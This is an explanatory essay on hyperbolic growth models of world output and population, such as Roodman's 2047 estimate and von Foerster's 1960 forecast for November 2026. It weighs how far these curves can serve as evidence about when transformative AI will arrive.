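# Long-run economic growth as evidence about when transformative AI will arrive

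## What does it mean to date transformative AI from the history of growth?

Some forecasters use the history of the world economy to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The method needs no knowledge of how AI systems work. It starts from a long series for gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Over the past twelve thousand years, GWP has grown at a rising percentage rate, and curves fitted to that record run to infinity, usually at some date this century.

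The best-known fit comes from Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. David Roodman was then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and his median date for infinite output is 2047. He does not believe that output will be infinite in 2047, and nobody else needs to believe it for the date to matter. The argument that links such a date to AI has five steps:

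1. World economic growth has sped up over thousands of years.
2. A simple curve, on which growth gets faster as the economy gets bigger, fits that record well and reaches infinity within this century.
3. Infinite output is impossible, so the curve must fail at some point. It may still be a sign that another large acceleration is on the way.
4. AI is the most plausible cause of another acceleration.
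5. The date at which the curve reaches infinity is therefore some evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

Someone can accept the early steps and reject the later ones. The history of growth bears directly on steps 1 and 2 only.

### The record

The growth rate is the percentage by which GWP rises in a year, and the doubling time is the number of years GWP takes to double. Doubling takes about 70 years at a growth rate of 1% and about 20 years at 3.5%.

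The figures below up to 2019 are Roodman's, in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. The 2025 figure extends his series using yearly growth rates from the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The growth rate for 2025 is the fund's newer October estimate of 3.5%, as given in Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026).

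| Year | GWP (billions of 1990 dollars) | Average growth per year since the row above | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 1.6 | – | – |
| 1 CE | 78 | 0.039% | 1,800 years |
| 1000 | 120 | 0.043% | 1,600 years |
| 1500 | 274 | 0.17% | 420 years |
| 1820 | 741 | 0.31% | 220 years |
| 1913 | 2,767 | 1.4% | 49 years |
| 1960 | 8,407 | 2.4% | 29 years |
| 2019 | 73,640 | 3.7% | 19 years |
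| 2025 | about 87,700 | 3.0% | 24 years |

The first doubling in Roodman's series took more than six thousand years. The one that ended in 2019 took nineteen.

The early rows are reconstructions with wide margins of error. The figure for 10,000 BCE is an estimate of 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, a standard allowance for bare subsistence. Long averages also hide setbacks. In Roodman's figures, GWP shrank between 1300 and 1400, and it grew faster from 5000 BCE to 1 CE (about 0.07% a year) than in the following thousand years. So growth has sped up over the long run, though in many individual centuries it did not. The last row covers only six years, including 2020, when the pandemic shrank the world economy by 2.7%, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

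Forecasters use the term "explosive growth" to mean GWP growth above about 30% a year, which is roughly ten times the recent rate and far above any rate in the table. At that pace the world economy would double in less than three years.

### The growth equation

Growth is accelerating when the growth rate itself rises, but most people who hear the term think of exponential growth, in which the rate is constant. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, the plain-language companion to Roodman (2020), gives the example of a virus whose carriers double in number every week. The number of carriers rises by more each week, but the growth rate stays at 100% a week. The world economy's doubling time, by contrast, has shrunk from millennia to decades.

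One short equation covers both cases:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is GWP, s is a constant that sets the pace of growth, and B is the scale effect, which measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth rate. If B is 0, Y^B is always 1, so the growth rate stays at s and growth is exponential. If B is above 0, a bigger economy grows at a faster percentage rate, and growth is hyperbolic, or superexponential.

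Small numbers make the difference plain. Take an economy of size 1 and set s at 5% a year.

| Size of the economy | Growth rate, B = 0 | Years to double, B = 0 | Growth rate, B = 1 | Years to double, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 13.9 | 5% | 10 |
| 2 | 5% | 13.9 | 10% | 5 |
| 4 | 5% | 13.9 | 20% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 5% | 13.9 | 40% | 1.25 |

(The rates are instantaneous, like continuously compounded interest. With B = 1 the first doubling takes 10 years because the rate climbs from 5% to 10% along the way.)

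With B = 0, the economy eventually passes any given size, but each doubling takes another 13.9 years, so it never reaches infinity at a finite date. With B = 1, the first doubling takes 10 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times of 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 years and so on sum to 20 years, so the economy doubles infinitely many times by year 20 and the curve reaches infinity at that date.

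This happens for any B above 0, even one below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the last, and when B is above 0 that factor is below 1, so the doubling times add up to a finite total. Roodman's preferred estimate of B for GWP is 0.55, at which each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before it.

The exact solution of the equation, for an economy that starts at size Y₀, is

Y(t) = (Y₀^(−B) − s × B × t)^(−1/B)

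where t is the number of years since the start. The quantity inside the brackets begins above zero and falls by the same amount every year. When it hits zero, Y is infinite. That happens at

t_c = Y₀^(−B) / (s × B)

which is the explosion date. In the example with B = 1 it comes to 1 / 0.05, or 20 years, as before.

### How many years are left

We can also write the solution in terms of the time remaining before the explosion date:

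Y(t) = (s × B × (t_c − t))^(−1/B)

Raise both sides to the power B, and Y^B equals 1 / (s × B × (t_c − t)). Multiply by s to get the growth rate. The two s's cancel, which leaves

growth rate = 1 / (B × years left to the explosion date)

So on a hyperbolic curve with a known B, the growth rate determines the time remaining, and vice versa. In the toy economy with B = 1, growth is 5% with 20 years left and 10% with 10 years left.

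*Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives an example of the rule and relies on GWP estimates by the economist Bradford DeLong. It puts the scale effect between 0.5 and 0.75, and says that an economy growing at 1% a year on this pattern would reach infinity after about 200 years. The rule gives the same figure at the low end of the range, since 1 / (0.5 × 0.01) is 200, and about 133 years at the high end.

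The rule can also be used to check whether the world is still on a given curve. In 2019, Roodman's median date of 2047 was 28 years away. With B at 0.55, a world on schedule should then have been growing at about 6.5% a year, but it grew at about 3%. Growth of 3% implies 61 years left and an explosion date around 2080, about three decades later than Roodman's median. (These figures are approximate for Roodman's own model, which adds random shocks to the curve.) The two dates differ because his model infers the pace of growth from the size of the economy and its whole past, while the rule, used this way, takes the actual growth rate from a single year.

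AI Impacts did a similar calculation for earlier periods, estimating when each period's growth trend would have reached infinity. Growth between 1 and 500 CE pointed to a date between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 to around 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 to the late twentieth century. That last date has passed, and AI Impacts reports that growth over the past half-century fell well behind the trend. The projected date depends on the period from which it is calculated.

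### From infinity to AI

Roodman resists throwing out a curve that fits the past but ends in an impossible infinity. He borrows from a 2001 paper by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who argued that infinities in a model "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". On their reading, the infinity marks the point at which something the model leaves out becomes too important to ignore.

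A change of regime can go in several directions. A formula for bacteria multiplying in a dish also breaks down, because the food runs out. Roodman thinks output might increase enormously without becoming infinite, and he names AI as the most plausible cause. He also thinks the economy might collapse, if its growth destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources. His list of possible large downside shocks includes climate change, nuclear winter and an engineered pandemic. The curve can't be used to predict whether a boom or a collapse will follow, and most economists would expect a third outcome, in which growth levels off.

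The case for AI as the cause of a boom rests on what has limited growth so far. For most of history, economies grew mainly by adding people. AI Impacts points out that if population drove growth, doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would need radical changes in fertility, and that birth rates fall as countries get richer. Machines that could stand in for human labour would loosen that limit, because they don't take twenty years to grow up. Roodman adds that people have already built machines that move, fly, see and calculate. In 2020 he thought machines still lacked the ability to make and carry out effective plans in complicated situations. Machines with that ability would make a great deal of new production possible.

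This argument is reasonable, but the growth curve alone does not support it. The growth equation has one variable, GWP, so extrapolating it gives a date, but linking that date to AI requires a separate judgement about technology. If that judgement is wrong, the date may still be informative about the economy, but it is not evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

### Outside view and inside view

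Roodman describes his exercise as an outside view, a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. An outside view forecasts from the record of similar cases rather than from the particulars of the case at hand, which an inside view uses. Someone planning a new kitchen takes the inside view when she adds up the days for plumbing, tiles and wiring, and the outside view when she asks her neighbours how long their kitchens took. Kahneman and Tversky found that forecasts improve when people add the outside view to the inside view.

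On the inside view, world growth is much less dramatic, settling at about 2.5% a year or less during this century. Roodman sets out this view, which his model is meant to test. Population growth is slowing, and even the high variant of the United Nations projections he used had it falling from about 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. Output per person in the United States, long one of the richest countries, has grown at a steady 1.7% a year since 1820. Adding 0.7% and 1.7% gives total growth of 2.4% a year.

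The world currently grows faster than that. On the inside view, this is because poorer countries can copy technology that richer ones had to invent, so they grow quickly for a while, as Japan did before it slowed down. According to the IMF, advanced economies grew by 1.9% in 2025 and emerging and developing ones by 4.4%. As more countries catch up, the second rate should fall towards the first. The fund's forecasts suggest this will happen slowly. In October, Business Standard reports, the fund expected world growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, and its April projection for 2031 was still 3.1%.

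If GWP grew at a steady 2.5% a year, it would double every 28 years and reach a little over six times its 2025 level by 2100. The world would be much richer without any explosion in growth.

It is hard to say how much weight each view deserves, and neither Roodman nor AI Impacts claims to know. Roodman says only that the outside view might add some insight and need not dominate. AI Impacts calls it unclear whether forecasters should look to the very long acceleration or to the sluggish recent decades, though it thinks the history is at least consistent with extreme increases in the growth rate. The inside view also extrapolates, since it projects two centuries of American growth forward and assumes that no new technology will change the rate.

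## How did a 1960 equation predict an infinite population in November 2026?

Long before Roodman, other researchers fitted curves that reach infinity at a particular date. In the best-known case, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday* that the world's population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. That date has now passed, and the population on the day was about 8.3 billion.

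Heinz von Foerster worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, and Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. They forecast population, and their equation is the growth equation from the previous section with population in place of GWP.

### Cooperation and the growth rate

Biologists often assume that a population's growth rate falls as its numbers rise. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food and space, so their population levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted this for creatures that can't communicate well, but argued that communication lets people form coalitions. In the extreme case, the whole population acts like one player in a game against nature. More people then make a stronger coalition, which reduces the dangers of the environment and raises living standards, so births exceed deaths by a wider margin.

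They turned this into an equation:

growth rate = s × N^(1/k)

N is the number of people, and s and k are constants to be found from the data. The exponent 1/k is the scale effect, B. The solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t is the date, t₀ is the explosion date (the authors called it "doomsday") and K is a constant that combines s and k.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption of a single human coalition. For most of the past two thousand years, people in Tasmania, Hawaii and Central Asia had no contact with one another. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, accept that this gave social scientists a fair reason to distrust such models. They reply that most people lived in a belt of connected societies across North Africa, Europe and Asia. Crops, ploughs and iron-working spread through this belt,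 iron-working within a few centuries. On this account, the curve describes that network, and isolated places such as Tasmania, with about 4,000 people, were too small to affect the total. The reply makes the premise more plausible, but it replaces cooperation with the spread of inventions, which is closer to the theory that economists later developed.

### Fitting the curve

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They dropped figures that seemed to be copies of one another, and they left 1958 itself out of the calculation. Then they used least squares, a method that picks the constants giving the smallest total squared error. The result was

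N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The population estimates typically differed from this curve by about 7%. The stated error on the date was 5.5 years either way, too large to determine the day of the week. The 0.87 in 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, and 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*.

Since k is 0.99, the scale effect is 1.01, almost the same as in the toy economy with B = 1. Each doubling of the population takes about half the time left before the explosion date.

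The 1960 paper also claimed that earlier rulers could have made the same forecast from the population figures of their own day. It said that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and it put its own error at about 10 years. Most of the improvement comes from the later forecasts being made closer to 2026. Charlemagne became emperor more than 1,200 years before then, so an error of 300 years is about a quarter of the time remaining. Elizabeth's error is also about a quarter, while Napoleon's and the paper's own are roughly a seventh.

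Extended backwards, the curve gives a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. Von Foerster and colleagues did this calculation for fun and remarked that the assumption of communication loses its meaning so far back, but they did not apply the same caution to the curve's predictions about the future.

The error of 5.5 years is also much too small, because it reflects only how precisely the data fix the date if the formula is exactly right. Physics of Risk's *End of the world in 2026?* has an interactive version of the model, in which an explosion date of about 2100 with k at 1.17 also gives a reasonably good fit.

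Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, makes a more basic criticism in an article summarised by Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026). He argues that the way a model is built determines in advance what results it can produce. That is true of the 1960 equation, in which the population reaches infinity for any finite positive k, so the data could affect only the date. Still, the choice of formula was not arbitrary, because the data did show acceleration up to the 1950s. Exponential growth would have required an enormous k, and the fitted value was close to 1. But the formula did not allow for a slowdown, so it could not show whether the acceleration would last.

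### Demographers against engineers

*Science* printed letters from mathematicians and demographers who called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to the historian Alan MacEachern in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Von Foerster and colleagues replied by defending both the mathematics and the conclusions. In 1962 the demographer Harold Dorn wrote, also in *Science*, that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) quotes him and reports another objection from demographers, that a population can't double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop.

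The biological objection is correct, but the formula breaks that particular limit only in about the last 18 months, from the spring of 2025. A tighter limit applies earlier. In 2020 the formula requires the population to grow by 14% in a year. Even if nobody died, that would take 14 births for every 100 people. If women of childbearing age are about a quarter of the population, each would need to have more than one baby every two years. So the demographers were right that the curve had to fail well before 2026, but they had much less success in predicting when.

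Von Foerster and his coauthors did not expect an infinite population. TIME (1960) reported that von Foerster was using the equation to warn of trouble ahead for any population whose growth keeps accelerating. He believed that food technology would keep up, and the paper's most famous line is that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death" rather than starve. The paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population at a chosen level. Keeping it steady requires births to match deaths, which in 1960 meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. The paper lists legislation and heavy taxes on larger families among the suggestions others had made.

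The equation describes hyperbolic growth, but many popular accounts get this wrong. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) calls the model exponential, as does Faktoje (2024), a fact-checking outlet that also says the population was supposed to double every year. Exponential growth at a constant 2% a year would have taken the three billion people of 1960 to only about 11 billion by 2026.

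### Thirty years ahead of schedule

The table compares the formula's values for the start of each year with actual population. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) gives the milestones of 3 billion people in 1960, 4 billion in 1974, 5 billion in 1987 and 6 billion in 1999. The 2024 figure of 8.2 billion is from the United Nations, as reported by IBTimes UK. The values for 1993, 2000 and 2020 are interpolated between those points.

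| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate on the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 1993 | 5.5 | about 5.5 | 2.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | about 6.0 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 | about 7.8 | 14% |

For three decades the real population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1975 the mathematician James Serrin checked the forecast in a *Science* article titled "Is 'Doomsday' on Target?". Blu Radio's *El estudio científico de 1960 que revela la fecha exacta* (2026) cites a review in *Science* that year, which compared the formula's 3.65 billion with a real population of 3.97 billion. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby repeated the check in 1987, and his title, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", appears with the rest of the exchange in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*. He was right, since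 the world had 5 billion people that year and the formula gives 4.7 billion. According to MacEachern, the equation was more accurate through the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers' projections.

MacEachern dates the equation's failure to about 1993, when the actual population began to fall behind the formula's prediction. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still had the population ahead in 1994, the halfway point between 1960 and the explosion date. This tiny difference could come from the choice of population estimates. The population then fell behind quickly, and by 2020 the formula gave more than three times the real number.

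Population growth slowed well before the total fell below the formula's curve. World population growth peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, on IBTimes UK's figures, or at 2.1% in 1970, on Johansen and Sornette's. Either figure is higher than the formula's rate for the same year, which explains why the population stayed ahead of the curve. But the milestones imply average growth of about 1.7% a year between 1974 and 1987, when keeping up with the formula required about 2.2%. So growth was already too slow for the curve when Umpleby published, although the lead built up during the 1960s kept the total above it until about 1993.

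A hyperbolic forecast can still seem to fit the size of the population or the economy after the pattern breaks, because size reflects all past growth and responds slowly. The growth rate changes first. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller and Columbia universities, made a similar point about timing in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026): "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right."

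MacEachern says population growth slowed because the world did what von Foerster and colleagues recommended and cut its birth rate, which is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Governments did not build a "peoplo-stat" to achieve this, and the birth rate fell mostly because families changed as countries grew richer. The population is still growing because people live longer and the death rate has fallen too. The United Nations projects that it will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

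### Later curves, other dates

Other researchers have since repeated the exercise with better data and have come up with very different dates.

Johansen and Sornette used United Nations population figures from year 0 to 1998, DeLong's series for world output and several stock-market indices. A plain hyperbolic curve fitted to population reached infinity in 2078. They then added oscillations that speed up as that date approaches, an idea borrowed from the physics of materials that crack under stress, and the best fit gave 2056. To test this, they refitted the curve after removing a few points from one end of the data or the other, and from these runs they settled on 2052, give or take 10 years. The run that stopped in 1970 gave clearly different results from the others.

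The oscillating curve reduced the typical error by a factor of about four. However, it has seven adjustable constants against four for the plain curve, and the population series has few points, so a closer fit is not surprising. The paper warns that such fits are "highly degenerate", meaning that many different curves fit almost equally well. To explain why population growth had already been falling for about thirty years, it argues that real systems never reach a mathematical infinity, because friction and limited size round off the curve as it gets close. On this reading, the slowdown after 1970 was a sign that the world had entered the transition. That could be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because both faster and slower growth then count in its favour.

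Andrey Korotayev and Artemy Malkov used the economist Angus Maddison's estimates of population and output for the years 1 to 1973. They fitted two curves to each series, with scale effects of 1 and 0.5. For output, the curve with 0.5 fit better, and it reaches infinity on 23 July 2005. They suggested that with Maddison's data, von Foerster could have announced this date as an economic doomsday alongside his 1960 forecast.

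Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, used a simpler method on Maddison's output figures. If the scale effect is exactly 1, then 1 divided by GWP falls in a straight line over time and reaches zero at the explosion date. For the years 1000 to 1955, Nielsen's line is

1/GWP = 0.01684 − 0.000008539 × year

with GWP in billions of 1990 dollars. In the year 1000 this gives a GWP of about 120 billion, the same as in Roodman's table. The line reaches zero in 1972. By 2016 that date was 44 years in the past, and Nielsen concluded that the economy had begun to leave the curve around 1955.

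| Forecast | Data | Scale effect | Explosion date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, from year 0 to before 1958 | 1.01 | 2026.9 ± 5.5 |
| Johansen and Sornette, plain curve | Population, 0–1998 | 0.53 | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette, with oscillations | Population, 0–1998 | about 0.74 | 2052 ± 10 |
| Korotayev and Malkov | Population, 1–1973 | 1 | 2014 |
| Korotayev and Malkov | Population, 1–1973 | 0.5 | 2065 |
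| Korotayev and Malkov | GWP, 1–1973 | 1 | 1987 |
| Korotayev and Malkov | GWP, 1–1973 | 0.5 | 2005 |
| Nielsen | GWP, 1000–1955 | 1 | 1972 |

The dates run from 1972 to 2078, and a good fit does not help to choose between them. All four of Korotayev and Malkov's curves account for more than 99.5% of the variation in the data, yet their dates are up to 78 years apart. In a series that grows this much, the last few points are far larger than all the others and account for most of the variation, so a curve that passes near them will score well even if it misses much of the earlier history.

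Much of the spread comes from the scale effect, because halving B doubles the time remaining at any given growth rate. Korotayev and Malkov's two population curves imply almost the same growth in 1973, 2.4% a year with B at 1 and 2.2% with B at 0.5, but the first reaches infinity 41 years later and the second 92 years later. Because the curves' recent growth rates are so similar, recent data can't show which value of B is right. Estimating B requires data on how growth changed over many centuries, which means relying on the oldest and least reliable figures.

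The predicted date also depends on the period the data cover. Johansen and Sornette found that a later explosion date fitted the recent population figures better and the early ones worse. For output, too, the date is later in studies with more recent data. Nielsen's data stop in 1955 and give an explosion date of 1972. Korotayev and Malkov's stop in 1973 and give 1987, with the same scale effect. Roodman's run to 2019 and give a median of 2047, with a scale effect of 0.55. These studies also differ in method, but if recent growth has been too slow for the curve, we would expect the date to keep moving later as new decades are added.

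Nielsen's results for separate regions vary even more. Western Europe's curve reaches infinity in 1929, the former Soviet Union's in 1897 and Asia's in 2040. Africa's curve for the years before 1820 reaches infinity in 2473, and its curve for the years after 1820 does so in 1972. This five-century shift came from a single change in Africa's growth, which Nielsen links to colonisation.

Korotayev and Malkov draw a more favourable lesson from the 1960 forecast. They argue that nobody thought the population would become infinite, so the real prediction was that the old pattern would soon end, and within a few years it did. Roodman makes the same argument about a change of regime, but the 1960 case supports it only weakly. The change was a slowdown that began about sixty years before the explosion date, so the forecast would have misled anyone who used 2026 to estimate when the change would happen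 or who expected a boom.

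## Why would a larger world grow faster?

Von Foerster and his students attributed accelerating growth to cooperation among people. Economists have since worked out a more exact explanation. More people have more ideas, everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, and better ideas let the world feed more people, who then have more ideas. This loop is the main theoretical reason to expect the scale effect, B, to be above zero.

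### Ideas that everyone can use

Any number of farmers can use the same plough design at the same time, though each needs their own plough. Economists call ideas "nonrival" for this reason. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, explains the consequence with computer chips. A chip maker can double its output by building a second identical factory and doubling its workers and materials, without inventing the chip again. If it also improves the design, output more than doubles.

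A person with a good idea is worth more to a large population than to a small one, and a large population contains more such people. William Petty, an early writer on the economics of taxation, made the second point in 1682, when he wrote that one "ingenious curious man" is easier to find among 4 million people than among 400. In 1968 the economist Edmund Phelps said he would not rerun history with half the population, for fear of losing Mozart.

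### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this argument into a model with equations for output, population and ideas.

Output depends on technology, people and land. Write A for the level of technology, P for the number of people, and z for land's share of output, which is the fraction that goes to landowners. Land is a fixed factor, meaning that nobody can make more of it by investing, so we can set its quantity to 1 and leave it out:

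Y = A × P^(1−z)

Kremer considers one third a generous estimate of z, because landlords who took a share of the harvest usually took less than half, and even in very poor economies people do some work other than farming. If z is one third and technology stays the same, doubling the population raises output by only 59%, so income per person falls by 21%.

Income per person is Y/P, which works out as A / P^z. Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that it always returns to a fixed subsistence level, y. When a better crop raises income, the population grows, and the extra people crowd onto the same land until income is back where it started. That gives

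P^z = A / y

so technology determines how many people there are. With z at a third, doubling A makes room for eight times as many people, and the population grows three times as fast as technology.

The third equation describes where ideas come from. Kremer supposes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and that an invention improves technology by a certain percentage:

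growth rate of A = g × P

Here g is research productivity per person. Since the population grows 1/z times as fast as technology,

growth rate of P = (g / z) × P

This is the growth equation with B equal to 1, which is almost exactly the curve that von Foerster and colleagues fitted in 1960. While income stays at subsistence, GWP is y multiplied by the number of people, so it follows the same curve.

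The model can't hold until the explosion date. Groth (2015), in *Michael Kremer's population-breeds-ideas model*, points out that people can only reproduce so fast, so at some point technology improves too quickly for the population to keep up, and income per person begins a lasting rise. Kremer reaches the same result in a fuller version of his model, in which population growth eventually slows because richer people have fewer children.

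An obvious objection is that the most populous countries have often not been the most inventive. One of Kremer's two replies is that technology crosses borders, so a country's own population is a poor guide to the ideas available to it. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but it could use technology invented by at least as many people. The loop therefore describes a connected world and need not hold for each country.

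Kremer also responds to the concern that crowding makes people poorer, and that poorer people may be less likely to invent anything. He calculates that, with technology held constant and z at a third, extra people would reduce the total flow of ideas only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. Over the long run, population in his model grows because technology has already made room for more people, so the growth doesn't make anyone poorer.

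### When ideas get harder to find

Kremer's simple model assumes that a million people improve technology by the same percentage each year whether they are starting from stone axes or steam engines. He also considers a more general idea production function, which he takes from Jones. An idea production function is an equation that gives the rate of technological progress from the research effort and the technology already reached:

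A' = δ × P^λ × A^(1−β)

A' is the amount by which technology improves in a year, and δ is a constant that sets the pace. The exponents λ and β describe two ways research can depart from the simple model.

The exponent λ measures how the flow of ideas responds to the number of people. If λ is 1, ten times as many people produce ten times as many ideas. It is below 1 if people often duplicate one another's work, and above 1 if they stimulate one another, as the economist Simon Kuznets thought they did in cities.

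The exponent β is the difficulty parameter, which measures how fast research productivity falls as technology advances. If β is 0, research never gets harder, as in the simple model. If β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries help later researchers improve technology by larger absolute amounts, but those amounts still shrink as a percentage of A. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage improvement that a given number of people can make. When β is above 1, Jones compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish have already been caught.

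To find B, divide both sides by A, which gives a growth rate of δ × P^λ / A^β for technology. In the Malthusian world A is y × P^z, so A^β is proportional to P^(β×z). The growth rates of technology and population are then both proportional to P^B, where

B = λ − β × z

Land's share appears in this formula because it determines how much technology has to improve for the population to grow by a given amount. Suppose again that z is a third and λ is 1. A population eight times as large needs technology twice as good. If β is 1, there are eight times as many people looking for ideas that are twice as hard to find, so technology grows four times as fast. If β is 3, the ideas are eight times as hard to find, which offsets the larger population, and the growth rate stays the same.

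| Difficulty parameter β | Scale effect B | Time for each doubling of population, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 79% |
| 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | −0.33 | 126% |

So B is above zero whenever λ is larger than β × z. Ideas can get much harder to find without stopping the acceleration, as long as the number of people looking for them grows faster than the difficulty. The limit on β depends heavily on land's share, z. Kremer considers a version of the model with capital, such as tools and buildings, where z might be only 0.1, which would allow β up to 10. Roodman cites an estimate of 3.1 for β in the United States since 1930, which is just over the limit if z is a third and far below it if z is a tenth.

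### Population size and population growth

If technology improved at a constant rate whatever the population, the population would grow at a constant rate too, and its size would not predict its growth rate. Kremer tested this with estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990, which give 37 periods of growth.

His basic regression fits a straight line relating the population's growth rate to its size. Each additional billion people goes with 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, and the line passes almost exactly through zero, as the simple model requires. For the population of about 1.6 billion in 1900, the line gives growth of 0.85% a year, and the actual rate over the next twenty years or so was 0.83%. For the 1980s it gives 2.3%, but the actual rate was 1.8%. Population estimates by three other authors give slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

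Fitting a straight line means assuming that B is 1. Kremer also estimated the exponent, and his estimates ran from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on whether he included the 1970s and 1980s and whether he gave longer periods more weight. Roodman cites the estimate of 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, which comes from the weighted data up to 1960. Kremer says that such estimates should be taken with "a grain of salt" because quite different exponents fit nearly as well.

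Roodman criticizes Kremer's statistical method for not tracking how a shock affects later growth. A plague in the first decade of a century leaves fewer people to have ideas, which also reduces growth in later decades, but the method adds a single random error to the growth rate for the whole period. To test how much this matters, Roodman generated 10,000 artificial histories from his own model and estimated B from each. The average estimate from Kremer's method was within about 0.02 of the true value, but its estimates varied nearly three times as widely as those from Roodman's method. Roodman's method was bound to have some advantage because the histories came from his model. Still, the result suggests that Kremer's figures are imprecise rather than badly biased.

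Kremer finds a scale effect of about 1 and Roodman one of 0.55, mostly because Kremer measures scale by population and Roodman by GWP. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) fits hyperbolic curves to both series and finds that GWP has grown roughly as the square of population, because people have become richer as well as more numerous. If growth is proportional to population, it is then proportional to the square root of GWP, which means a B of 0.5. In a comment on Ben Garfinkel's forum post *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman argued that the exact value of B matters less than whether it is above 0.

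The regression can't show that ideas are the reason, because Bellina and colleagues get the same population curve from a model that contains neither ideas nor land. They assume that births depend on the number of possible pairs of people, which rises with the square of the population. This is hard to believe, since people in a country of a hundred million don't have a hundred times as many children each as people in a country of one million. But the model shows that a good fit to a hyperbola is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. The paper also attributes the infinite population to continuous time. In a version of the model that moves forward in steps, the population still grows explosively but is finite at every date.

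Kremer does find evidence against one rival explanation, in which technology sped up by itself because each invention made the next one easier, and population growth was only a result. To match the history without any effect from population size, λ would have to be 0 and β about −3, so that every doubling of technology would make technology grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth did not speed up by anything like that much. Kremer concludes that β can't be below zero, in which case a B of about 1 requires λ to be at least about 1. He admits that β might once have been strongly negative and then changed, but finds this less plausible than a model in which research needs people.

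### Regions cut off by the sea

Everything in the world-population series rises together, so a comparison between separate populations would be better evidence. Kremer found one at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, when melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges that had joined the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The regions then had almost no contact with each other until about 1500 CE. If they all began with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more people and so should have developed faster.

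Their technology in 1500 ranked in that order. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians were too, and they lacked several tools that the mainlanders had, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and bone needles. Kremer points out that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of the four regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24.

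He also used his model to predict each region's population density. He started every region at 0.031 people per square kilometre and set research productivity so that the prediction for the Old World was correct.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | Actual people per km² | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
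| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts that density would hardly change in the two small regions and would rise most in the largest. But its predicted density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual figure. Matching the Old World also requires population growth to respond to population size about six times as strongly as in the regression on world population. Kremer suggests that part of the mismatch comes from poor estimates of the population in 10,000 BCE, and part from counting sub-Saharan Africa with the rest of the Old World even though there was little contact across the Sahara.

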